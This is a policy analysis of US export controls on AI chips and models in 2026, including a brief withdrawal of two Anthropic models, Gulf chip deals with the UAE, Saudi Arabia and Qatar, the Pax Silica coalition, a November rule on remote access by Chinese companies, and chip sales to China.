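On 12 June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. BIS cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit the models' use for hacking. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model itself. Customers regained access on 1 July.

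Foreign customers lost the two models for 19 days. They could still use Anthropic's weaker models or its competitors' models, and the order did not affect chips in foreign data centres. A company that had built its product around Fable 5 would have had to switch models immediately, without warning and without knowing when access would return.

Rival suppliers responded quickly. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. Rio published its model a day later. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, promoted its system as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

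Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the Chinese, Brazilian and Japanese releases as responses to the order and conclude that foreign governments learned from it that depending on American AI is a risk. The lesson is plausible, but these examples are weak evidence that customers learned it. Developing a model takes more than a day, so the order can have affected only the releases' timing and advertising. Z.ai, Sakana and Palantir also had products to sell, which gave them a reason to say that customers should worry.

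Buyers' later behaviour suggests a smaller effect. The Chinese share on OpenRouter was 52 per cent in April and 54 per cent in September, so most of the rise came before the withdrawal, although the two counts may not be fully comparable. Chip buyers did not pull back either. Egypt chose Nvidia technology in September, Humain expanded its Nvidia plans in October and Qatar signed its chip deal in November. They may have concluded that American chips were safe to buy but that they should not rely on a single American model. Contract renewals in 2027 will be better evidence, because large organisations rarely replace a supplier within three months.

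The episode demonstrated control more than influence. Washington could stop a service within hours, but it asked no foreign government for anything in return.

### Sovereign AI and India's hedging

Many governments call their answer to this risk "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run under its own laws and without another government's continuing permission. Few countries could achieve this at every layer. Chavez distinguishes full-stack sovereignty, in which a country has authority over its data, infrastructure and models, from a hybrid form that combines local ownership with American technology and conditions, and the Gulf projects are of the hybrid kind.

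Governments apply the word "sovereign" to very different systems. Egypt's planned "sovereign" data centre would use Nvidia technology, while Malaysia's "sovereign" project could use Huawei's chips. Saudi officials have called Humain's Nvidia chips a sovereign asset, even though Humain needs American permission to buy more. These governments seem to care most about who holds their data and who runs the machines. A foreign chip supplier can satisfy both concerns more easily than a foreign cloud company.

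Hedging, or keeping more than one supplier available, is cheaper insurance than building everything at home. India is a good example. The Biden administration courted it as a partner against China but limited its access to chips by putting it in the middle group of the AI Diffusion Rule. Since 2024 the Indian government has subsidised a shared pool of computing power and the development of Indian models. In early 2025 it also announced plans to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would keep the data in India. However, most of the subsidised chips are American, and India has signed the Pax Silica declaration. India therefore depends on the United States for hardware, which has few other suppliers, but keeps its choice of models open.

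Price matters as well as politics. Olander argues that a cheap Chinese model may be more useful to developers in poorer countries than a slightly better American one that requires an expensive subscription and a foreign cloud.

Some governments hedge in their diplomacy too. In July 2026 Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promotes open models and has recruited 29 countries. Indonesia joined, although it also wants American chips. Washington has since tightened its licence requirements for those chips. A country that hedges by dividing its spending may get smaller data centres, and it needs staff who know several systems. A government that remembers June 2026 may find these drawbacks acceptable.

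### The partner's own leverage

American companies also depend on the Gulf, whose governments can supply the money, electricity and sites they need. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at about $725 billion. The UAE's pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years averages $140 billion a year, and only part of that is for AI. Amazon or Microsoft could therefore manage without Emirati money, but a company that raises most of its capital from outside investors might find that money harder to replace.

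Control of the site gives the host government stronger leverage. An American operator can choose another country before it builds, but once it has spent billions of dollars in Abu Dhabi, it cannot move the buildings and power connections. The government could then raise electricity prices, delay permits or ask for more access to data. The reported allocation of four-fifths of the chips to American companies gives them more control over the machines but also exposes more of their money and customers to decisions in Abu Dhabi.

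Companies in this position may lobby Washington on the partner's behalf. Nvidia's chief executive was already frustrated by the delay to G42's licences in 2025, before most of the American money went into the campus. A future administration that wanted to refuse replacement chips would have to consider the American companies that needed them. Chavez reports that Humain aims to handle 7 per cent of the world's AI work by 2030, and reaching that target could increase the partner's leverage further.

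Gulf governments' leverage is limited for now. A government that mistreated one American operator would discourage the others, and Huawei could not fill a gigawatt campus in their place.

### Supply that Washington can cut

Supporters of the deals can reply that Washington should want the power to cut off supply, because the threat of refusing future licences gives partners a reason to keep their promises. On this view, buyers' unease about June 2026 is an unavoidable part of selling powerful technology safely, and customers that follow the rules have little reason to worry.

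The reply works better for chips than for models. If Washington refuses the next shipment, a buyer can keep using its installed chips while it negotiates or looks for another supplier. But Washington can cut off access to a model on American servers overnight. A cautious buyer therefore has a reason to buy American chips and run Chinese open-weight models on them, which is the combination Ball wanted to prevent.

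Clear rules would help, because buyers can live with the risk of losing supply if they know what would trigger a cutoff and can avoid it. American officials offered the UAE something close to such rules in March 2026, when they tied its access to chips to security compliance. But the June order came without notice, and the stated reason was a possible flaw in Anthropic's safeguards, which no foreign customer could have prevented by following the rules.

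A large customer could ask to keep a copy of the model in its own data centre, so that the service would continue if Washington cut off access from the United States. But Washington would then lose the control that makes the sale safe for it, and thieves would have another copy to steal.

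## Which other countries the Gulf approach fits

Only Qatar, another rich Gulf monarchy, has made a deal like those of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. With other countries, Washington has used looser technology agreements, licences for single projects, new export controls and a coalition called Pax Silica. Whether the Gulf approach could work more widely depends on which features of the Gulf states were necessary for it.

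### Necessary and helpful conditions

The UAE and Saudi Arabia had six advantages when they negotiated:

- state capital, held in sovereign wealth funds, to pay for chips and data centres
- cheap power and plenty of land
- rulers who could decide quickly
- a national AI company to receive the chips
- reliance on the United States for defence
- money to invest in America.

These would have mattered little if Gulf companies had been free to buy the chips, because a government has no reason to offer Washington anything for permission its companies don't need. The licence requirement is therefore necessary, and it is the only condition Washington can create by itself.

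A partner must also offer something Washington wants. The Gulf states offered mostly investment, but rare earths or components could serve instead, as Moolenaar suggested.

State capital is the quickest way to pay for the data centres, but an American operator can finance its own site, so a government without a rich fund could still host one. That government would then have few or no chips of its own. The country also needs enough electricity for the number of chips it wants. Most countries could supply the roughly 70 megawatts that G42's first 35,000 chips need, but at the same rate a deal for 300,000 chips would need 600 megawatts.

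Fast decisions, a national AI company and reliance on American defence are helpful but not necessary. Quick decisions in Abu Dhabi did not prevent the six-month wait for G42's approval, because the delay was in Washington. A national company gives BIS one large buyer to inspect instead of dozens of importers, but a private company could also be that buyer. Dependence on American forces makes a government's promises more believable, because a government that broke them could lose American protection as well as chips. But Japan also depends on American forces and has never had to bargain for chips.

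### Qatar

Qatar meets all these conditions. It has a large sovereign wealth fund, abundant natural gas and a hereditary ruler, and it hosts Al Udeid, the largest American air base in the Middle East. It set up a national AI company, QAI, in December 2025.

In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise 300,000 chips through 2028, of which QAI can have up to 100,000. That maximum is one third of the total, compared with the one fifth reported for the Emirati company G42, which would have given QAI 60,000 chips.

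QAI has a larger share of a much smaller total. Spreading Qatar's chips evenly over the 25 months from the announcement to the end of 2028 gives these approximate annual figures:

| Chips a year | UAE (reported in 2025) | Qatar (published ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| National company | 100,000 | 47,000 |
| US operators | 400,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 142,000 |

Qatar has about 3 million residents and the UAE about 11 million, so each country's total works out to roughly 45 chips a year for every 1,000 people. That is more than either country needs for its own use, so both would have to sell most of the computing power to foreign customers.

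Qatar's deal is less generous than Morningstar's comparison makes it look. Morningstar compared Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 that Washington approved for each of Qatar's neighbours in 2025, but those approvals covered only G42 and Humain, and American companies in the UAE had separate licences. QAI's 100,000 chips are a fairer comparison, although they are promised over a period running through 2028, while the 35,000 were a first instalment.

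The Qatari ceiling is looser in one respect, because the announcement gives only a number of "advanced chips", whereas the 2025 approvals capped computing power. If the chips on sale in 2028 are twice as powerful as those of 2026, Qatar could get twice the computing power from the same number of chips by waiting until then to buy, unless the unpublished terms prevent it.

The security terms cover physical and remote access and require checks on customers' identities, and BIS monitors compliance. The department said the terms were similar to those of "prior deals" in the region. That similarity is good evidence that officials now have a fairly standard set of conditions, though it is still not public.

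The investment term is vaguer. The department said the chip deal "follows" the economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion that President Trump announced in May 2025. American investment is only part of that total, and the department did not make the chips conditional on it. It also did not announce any rule like the UAE's promise to match its data centres with American ones.

Qatar and the United States also signed an AI partnership at their annual strategic dialogue in Washington. The two countries promised easier access to technology, investment in both directions and closer ties between companies, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026). A memorandum on critical minerals encourages joint investment in mining. This State Department framework and the Commerce Department's promise of chips came within days of each other, whereas G42's approval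 came six months after the UAE's framework.

Qatar shows that the Gulf terms can be reused, but it is a weak test of whether they suit a different kind of country, because it had most of the same advantages in May 2025. It still waited 18 months for chips. It founded QAI in the meantime, which may have helped by giving Washington a buyer to deal with. Washington may also have dealt with the two larger countries first.

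### Israel's company plan

A week after the Qatar announcement, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its Blackwell and Rubin chips in Israel by 2030. This is a forecast of what companies will use, while Qatar's figure is a limit on what the US government will authorise. Morningstar nevertheless added the two together in its headline to get a total of up to 500,000 chips.

Nothing published about the Israeli plan resembles the Gulf deals. Nvidia announced no national cap on chips, no split of chips between local and American companies, and no Israeli investment in the United States. Israel was exempt from the controls that BIS extended to the Middle East in 2023, so its government did not need to make concessions to get permission.

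Israel has close defence ties with Washington and a strong technology industry, in which Nvidia is a large employer. It has neither a Gulf-sized sovereign fund nor a national AI company like G42. The plan suggests that a country can obtain chips on the scale of a Gulf deal without most of the Gulf's advantages, provided that companies see enough demand and Washington doesn't block the sales. Obtaining the chips may also take longer. If Nvidia's partners have until the end of 2030, 200,000 chips come to about 50,000 a year, roughly a third of Qatar's rate.

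### Japan, South Korea and Britain

In September and October 2025 the United States signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Britain, Japan and South Korea. These memoranda cover cooperation in AI, quantum computing and other fields. The Japanese and South Korean versions include joint promotion of full-stack AI exports, which treats both countries as suppliers as well as customers.

None of the three sets a limit on chips, because these allies' companies can generally buy them without a licence. A government bargain over chips would add little, as South Korea's case shows. In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies including Samsung, Hyundai and Naver. That is close to Qatar's ceiling, and Seoul did not have to negotiate a quota or accept American inspections to get the chips.

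The missing condition is therefore the licence requirement. Japan and South Korea, at least, have the money. In their 2025 trade agreements, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, in return for lower tariffs. The exchange resembles the Gulf deals, with access to the American market in place of access to chips.

In Britain's case, the investment was to come from America, with American technology companies promising £31 billion when the two governments signed their agreement. Britain has expensive electricity and no large sovereign wealth fund, so it would struggle to offer Gulf terms even if it needed licences. Washington could still apply pressure, and in December 2025 it suspended work on the agreement because of trade disputes.

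Washington could in theory gain more leverage over these allies by imposing licence requirements on them. That would revive the resentment that the Trump administration gave as a reason for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule. These allies include the countries that make much of the world's memory and chipmaking equipment, and their companies could retaliate against Nvidia.

### Armenia and Kazakhstan

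Armenia and Kazakhstan are closer to the Gulf in one important respect, since their companies need American licences for advanced chips, but both countries have much less to spend than the Gulf states.

Armenia signed a memorandum on AI and semiconductors with the United States in August 2025, at a White House summit on peace with Azerbaijan. The Commerce Department later approved Nvidia chips for a data centre with an initial cost of $500 million, planned by Firebird, an AI cloud start-up. Armenia has no Gulf-style sovereign fund, and its national company is in effect private. The country also relied on Russia for its defence for most of its independent history.

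Armenia could offer diplomatic cooperation. At the same summit, it agreed to give American companies a leading role in developing a transport route across its territory. No published document describes the chips as a reward for this, but the case suggests that Washington will license a modest project for a country that cannot pledge billions.

Kazakhstan announced in November 2025 that it planned to buy up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips. Judging roughly by the Qatar deal, that would buy up to about 30,000 chips, close to the number Washington first approved for G42. The Qatar deal covers 300,000 chips for "tens of billions of dollars." If that means at least $20 billion, each chip costs about $67,000 or more, probably including the server around it.

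Kazakhstan has state funds, energy, land and a president who can decide quickly. It also has minerals that the United States wants, and an American company agreed to develop tungsten deposits there in the same month. But it lacks an American defence guarantee and has long borders with Russia and China. Washington would have less influence over the government if relations worsened, so a licence for Kazakhstan depends more on inspection.

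Both countries could probably support a small version of the Gulf model, with a few tens of thousands of chips at one or two sites. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered that number manageable even for the Gulf. Neither country could offer enough investment to make the deal politically valuable in Washington, so their licences may be easier to delay or forget.

### The rule of November 2026

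Companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil lost their licence-free access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026, when the new Bureau of Industry and Security rule took effect. The Commerce Secretary must consult the Secretary of State or the national security adviser before adding more countries.

The exemption for companies with an American headquarters or parent favours the same companies as the Gulf deals do. The reported 80 per cent share for American companies in the UAE was negotiated, whereas in Malaysia their advantage comes from the rule itself, with no ceiling on chips and no role for the Malaysian government.

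The rule's other main part covers data centres anywhere in the world, including the Gulf, that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Until November, American export law largely did not cover these rentals. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Johor or Jakarta.

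Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 300 of the newer GB200s.

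BIS closed two obvious ways around the limit:

- It adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several buildings.
- The rule applies to later changes of use. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it then rents a large number to a Chinese company.

Systems that recommend products or videos on commercial websites are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Johnson reported that this period also covers companies with pending chip sales, but Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way.

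BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. Washington could restrict imports from their countries, require more licences or lower their status under its export rules. The threat gives governments a reason to police their own data centres, even if they never promised Washington anything.

The rule took effect at once, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. In *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026), a regional head of the American data centre company Digital Realty stressed that it was "still an interim rule". Governments therefore have a couple of months to ask for better terms.

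### Controls in South-East Asia and deals in the Gulf

The official explanation for the different treatment is chip diversion. Days before the rule, news reports alleged that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. Ang reported that Indonesian officials raided its local subsidiary and found unused server racks without the chips. Malaysia began checking whether imported chips had left the country.

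These reports help explain why Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia are on the list, but not why Brazil is. Diversion alone also can't explain why Washington chose deals in the Gulf, where officials had similar fears about G42 and a more serious allegation about the transfer of military technology.

Market structure is probably a better explanation. Most of the Gulf chips go to a few very large buyers, and the local ones answer to the ruler. If G42 breaks a promise, BIS knows whom to hold responsible, and Abu Dhabi can make the company obey. Chips in South-East Asia pass through many private cloud companies, brokers and data centre owners, some of which may have hidden Chinese customers. The Malaysian government could sign an agreement with Washington and still not know what those companies were doing. A national AI company makes the security terms of a chip deal much easier to enforce, though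 a deal is possible without one.

Money probably mattered as well. The Gulf governments could offer Washington investment on a scale that Indonesia or Thailand could not match, which gave officials an extra reason to trust them rather than control them. This is hard to prove, because no official would cite investment as the reason for a security rule.

The rule and the deals also came from different parts of the government. Although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS does not usually attribute its own rules to others so plainly. Eight days later, its parent department announced the Qatar deal. Different officials pursuing different aims may partly explain what looks from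 abroad like one policy that rewards some countries and punishes others.

The Gulf states faced controls for about 18 months before they got deals, and the five countries may now be at the start of the same process. If Washington wanted leverage, as Just Security predicted, it is likely to offer approvals soon in return for security promises or investment. If it was worried only about diversion, it is likely to reward better customs checks and inspections whether or not the country invests in America.

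The first responses are consistent with both explanations. According to Ang, Singapore said it was discussing the details with American authorities, and Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. Thailand's deputy commerce minister, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared and did not want to become a transit point for chips going to China. Ang reported no offer of investment from any of the three countries.

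Singapore is the most plausible future partner of the five. It has large sovereign funds, an efficient government and a strong interest in its reputation as a reliable place to do business. It lacks land and spare power, so many data centres serving Singapore are across the border in Johor, Malaysia. A joint arrangement could combine Singapore's money and administration with Malaysia's sites. But BIS would then have to rely on two governments, and Malaysia is also considering Huawei's chips.

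Brazil has the land and a good deal of renewable electricity, but no fund like Abu Dhabi's. Indonesia has a large domestic market and a new sovereign fund, but the money has many urgent uses at home. Thailand is an American treaty ally, which may help it win trust. All three could promise inspections more easily than tens of billions of dollars.

South-East Asian governments also have to decide how closely to align with either superpower. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* treats that choice and preventing chip diversion as the region's two dilemmas. The November rule connects them, because a country that wants to keep Chinese cloud customers may now have to limit those customers' computing power to keep its supply of American chips.

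### Poorer swing markets

Egypt, Kenya and most other countries that could still adopt either American or Chinese AI ("swing markets") cannot meet the terms of the Gulf deals, though the price of the chips is often not the main obstacle.

At Qatar's minimum price of about $67,000 per chip, 500 advanced chips would cost around $34 million. That many chips would be enough for a small government data centre, and even a fairly poor country could finance them, perhaps with a loan. Such a country could be an ordinary customer for American chips, but it could not buy special treatment as the UAE did, because the UAE's investment pledge averages $140 billion a year, about the size of Kenya's whole economy.

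Many poorer countries don't need special treatment, because their companies can import the chips without a licence. Promotion is the useful policy for them, though it gives Washington less leverage than control over licences does.

Egypt is unusual because the 2023 controls on the Middle East apply there. The country could not offer Gulf-style investment, but Huawei's bid there prompted the State Department to look for an American alternative. A swing market's main leverage is thus its freedom to choose a Chinese supplier. That leverage depends on a credible Chinese offer, but Huawei has few chips to spare for export.

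A government that bargains this way also has a reason to keep both suppliers interested. It might buy American servers one year and threaten to buy Chinese ones the next to get a better price. Washington wanted the Gulf states to loosen their ties with China in exchange for chips, but it may make an offer to a swing market only because that market has such ties.

Gulf investors could fill some of the funding gap, as G42 did when it joined Microsoft's project in Kenya. The host country would get a data centre without paying for it, but its government would have to deal with an American operator and an Emirati investor, each with its own interests. It would also have little say over a site it did not finance.

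### Pax Silica

The State Department has tried a different approach with countries that cannot make a Gulf deal or don't need one. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs for AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the coalition's aim as building a group of trusted partners to compete with China. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain signed the founding declaration with the United States. Qatar and the UAE followed as the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute (2026).

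In a bilateral chip deal, the partner is mainly a buyer and investor. Pax Silica also includes countries as suppliers, such as Japan for chipmaking materials or Kazakhstan for minerals. In the founding declaration, the signatories say they will try to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. They do not promise anyone a set number of chips, and countries can join without pledging to invest in America.

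The coalition had grown quickly to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by mid-2026, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Some members have their own reasons for joining. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", which includes making more chips at home. Pursuing that goal could reduce the dependence on American technology that Washington hopes to encourage.

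In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on the opportunities of AI. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, also announced Pax Pass. The scheme would use advance approval and cargo checks to speed partners' shipments of AI equipment through Panama. Faster shipping is a modest benefit compared with 300,000 chips, but many countries could share it.

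A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026. The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration. It sets out a common way to identify two kinds of assets that need protection, as described in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026):

- sensitive technologies, including materials, software and manufacturing knowledge that could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage
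- critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks and communications systems.

The signatories promised to enforce their own protective policies more strongly and proposed five working groups, including ones on the use of AI in industry, supply chains and security. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) presented the declaration as a further step in Israeli, Emirati and Qatari cooperation with Washington. Saudi Arabia did not sign despite having a chip deal, so the two groups of trusted partners only partly overlap.

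Singapore is the clearest evidence that membership in Pax Silica does not protect even a founding partner from being treated as a diversion risk. It was the only South-East Asian country to sign the original declaration (Fortune, 2025), and it also signed the San Francisco Declaration. BIS's statement on the new chip controls, which cover Singapore, carries the same date as the San Francisco Declaration, so Washington evidently saw the controls as compatible with the partnership.

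Qatar had the opposite experience. It signed the San Francisco Declaration and received its chip deal eight days later. But it obtained the chips in direct talks with Washington, which had more to gain from Qatar's money than from its membership in Pax Silica. Pax Silica can help governments build trust and agree on security standards, but American licensing officials still make the decisions that matter most to a buyer, one country at a time.

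Bean lists criticisms that the coalition is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Because its terms are not binding, the coalition is easy to join and therefore useful for countries with little to offer, but members can also ignore their promises with few consequences.

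The Gulf approach would also be harder to apply in the Philippines, where the government has to persuade voters and a different president could later abandon the project. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub there, the size of about 3,000 football fields. If these are American fields, the site would cover about 16 square kilometres, compared with 26 for the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Abu Dhabi's rulers can reserve that much land with little public argument.

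### The cases compared

The table gives rough judgements of each country's position. "Licence" refers to whether local companies need American permission for advanced chips, and "capital" refers to state money for chips and data centres.

| Country | Licence | Capital | Power and land | Fast decisions | National AI company | US defence ties | Money for the US | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
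| UAE | Yes in 2025; approved buyers now exempt | Yes | Yes | Yes | G42 | Strong | Yes | Chip deal |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Humain | Strong | Yes | Chip deal |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | QAI | Strong | Yes | Chip deal |
| Israel | No | Some | Limited | Partly | No | Strong | Little | Company plan |
| Japan | No | Yes | Limited | Partly | No | Strong | Yes, for lower tariffs | Technology agreement |
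| South Korea | No | Yes | Limited | Partly | No | Strong | Yes, for lower tariffs | Technology agreement and company plan |
| Britain | No | Some | Limited | Partly | No | Strong | Little | Technology agreement |
| Armenia | Yes | Little | Limited | Partly | No, but one private start-up | Weak | Little | Memorandum and licensed project |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | No clear equivalent | Weak | Little | Purchase plan |
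| Singapore | Since November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Moderate | Yes | New controls |
| Malaysia | Since November 2026 | Some | Yes | Partly | No | Weak | Some | New controls |
| Indonesia | Since November 2026 | Some | Yes | Partly | No | Weak | Little | New controls |
| Thailand | Since November 2026 | Little | Some | Partly | No | Strong | Little | New controls |
| Brazil | Since November 2026 | Some | Yes | Partly | No | Weak | Little | New controls |
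| Egypt | Yes | Little | Some | Yes | No | Moderate | Little | Company agreement |
| Kenya | No | Little | Some | Partly | No | Moderate | Little | Company project |

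## What precedent the Gulf deals set

After the war with Iran began in 2026, Emirati officials asked the White House for better access to American technology. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after Washington made it a major defence partner in 2016, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal. India entered Country Group A:5 in 2018, after joining three of the four international regimes through which governments coordinate export controls. When the UAE entered the group in July 2026, it became the only member that belongs to none of the four regimes, as Freifeld reported. Other countries seeking similar access can now cite the UAE's entry as a precedent.

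How much that would help depends on the kind of precedent:

- A legal precedent is a rule that another country or company can invoke, in court if necessary.
- An administrative precedent is a procedure that officials reuse because it already exists.
- A bargaining precedent is a set of terms that the next country expects to get.

Export licensing creates very little legal precedent. BIS judges requests case by case, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau from the usual duty to consult the public before changing a rule. The act also removes the normal route for challenging a federal agency's decision in court. Saudi Arabia therefore has no legal claim to the UAE's status. The July procedure for approving more companies covers only those in the UAE.

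The deals set more administrative precedent. The Commerce Department reused its earlier Gulf security terms for Qatar, and BIS could write a list of approved Saudi companies by copying the Emirati list and changing the names. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs considered the Emirati list a departure from BIS's practice of trusting most A:5 countries as a whole, because American officials now vet specific parties inside the UAE.

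Whether the deals set a bargaining precedent depends on what other governments think they can get. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) predicted that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would seek the UAE's status. Senator Warren asked Lutnick, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), whether BIS planned to add more countries from outside the regimes. But a partner cannot count on getting its neighbour's terms. Four months after the UAE's upgrade, Qatar accepted a ceiling on its chips, and Commerce announced no change to Qatar's country group.

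### Access in exchange for investment

The UAE is the clearest case of Washington trading chips for investment. Lutnick reportedly held up G42's approval until the Emiratis finalised their American investments, and the draft chip rule of March 2026 could have required investment from other very large buyers. When BIS upgraded the UAE in July, it mentioned the country's promise to match its data centres with American ones, according to The Jerusalem Post.

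Supporters can defend the exchange on security grounds. Chips sent to Abu Dhabi add to another country's computing power, but a matching data centre in Texas helps preserve the American lead. The investment also gives the UAE assets in the United States that it would not want to put at risk.

CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that export controls should not be used for bargaining. In its account, Washington used to adjust them only when an adversary changed its behaviour, a new threat appeared or technology reduced an old risk. An investment pledge meets none of these conditions. If Washington relaxes a control for money, other governments may doubt that the control was ever about security. An ally that adopted the same control could also find that its companies gave up sales for nothing.

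That would be a serious problem, because American controls on chipmaking depend on foreign equipment suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands. CSIS's history is slightly oversimplified, though, since India's trade benefits also followed a defence partnership.

### Chip sales to China

Washington has bargained in a similar way with China, its main rival. According to CSIS, the US agreed in June 2025 to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip, as part of a truce in which Beijing promised to license exports of rare earths. On 11 August President Trump added a condition: to get licences to sell the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, Nvidia and AMD would have to pay the US government 15 per cent of the revenue.

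Within three months of the Abu Dhabi announcement, the administration had used chip export approvals to seek investment from the UAE, rare earths from China and cash from American companies. CSET called the revenue share an example of "pay-to-export", which it feared would weaken American leverage and normalise sales of advanced technology with little oversight. The payment requires nothing of the Chinese buyer and gives Washington a financial reason to approve more sales.

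The H20 sales came out of a dispute over tariffs and rare earths, so the Gulf deals did not necessarily cause them. The same officials might have made the same bargain anyway.

In January 2026 BIS put part of its China policy into a general rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers them case by case, along with applications for comparable or weaker chips, if the exporter meets certain conditions:

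- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China.
- The exports cannot delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.
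- The buyer must check its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter also has to list remote users from countries such as China, Russia and Iran.

The rule's conditions concern supply and security, not any money Washington collects from these sales by other means. Any exporter can read them and judge whether to apply, and BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. The security conditions for G42, Washington's Emirati partner, remain unpublished, so the public knows less about them than about the conditions for Chinese buyers.

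BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in most other countries. Alibaba could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia.

### Access as a reward for military help

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) openly presents the July upgrade as recognition of the UAE's military help.

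There is a reasonable case for the policy. Most other members of Group A:5 belong to NATO or are close allies, so military partnership has long come with easier trade. The upgrade also covers equipment that the Emirati armed forces could use alongside American forces. Accepting the risk of Iranian missiles is also better evidence of a government's loyalty than merely signing a declaration.

A country may be a good ally but bad at protecting chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data centre secure.

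Military help alone does not explain why the UAE has a status that, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), no other Middle Eastern country has. Israel carried out the strikes with the United States, so its claim on that basis would be at least as strong. Its companies can already buy advanced chips, however, so it would gain mainly from easier access to military and satellite technology. A government that joins the next American campaign may still expect a similar reward, and Washington would find it awkward to raise security problems during the fighting.

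### Approved companies in a favoured country

Approving companies by name lets Washington give a friendly country more access to chips without extending that access to every importer there. BIS can add or remove one company without changing the country's status. This is the easiest of the four possible precedents to reuse, and it would suit Saudi Arabia, where BIS could approve Humain and a few American cloud companies.

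However, the list need not include the purchaser or any intermediary, according to the Federal Register. An investment company could apparently buy chips for a G42 data centre without being on the list, as long as G42 received and used them. BIS would know who uses the chips but might know less about who paid for them and what the investor expects in return.

The list also favours the companies already on it. IBM and Salesforce are not on it, although Commerce chose both to lead packages under its exports programme. They can apply, but the published criteria are broad, so a rejected company could not easily tell whether it had failed on security or lacked influence in Washington.

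### MGX and the Trump family's business

The concern about influence is most serious for MGX, an Emirati investment company. MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid with USD1, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. World Liberty Financial, a company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, issues the token. An issuer usually holds safe assets to back its tokens and keeps the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation.

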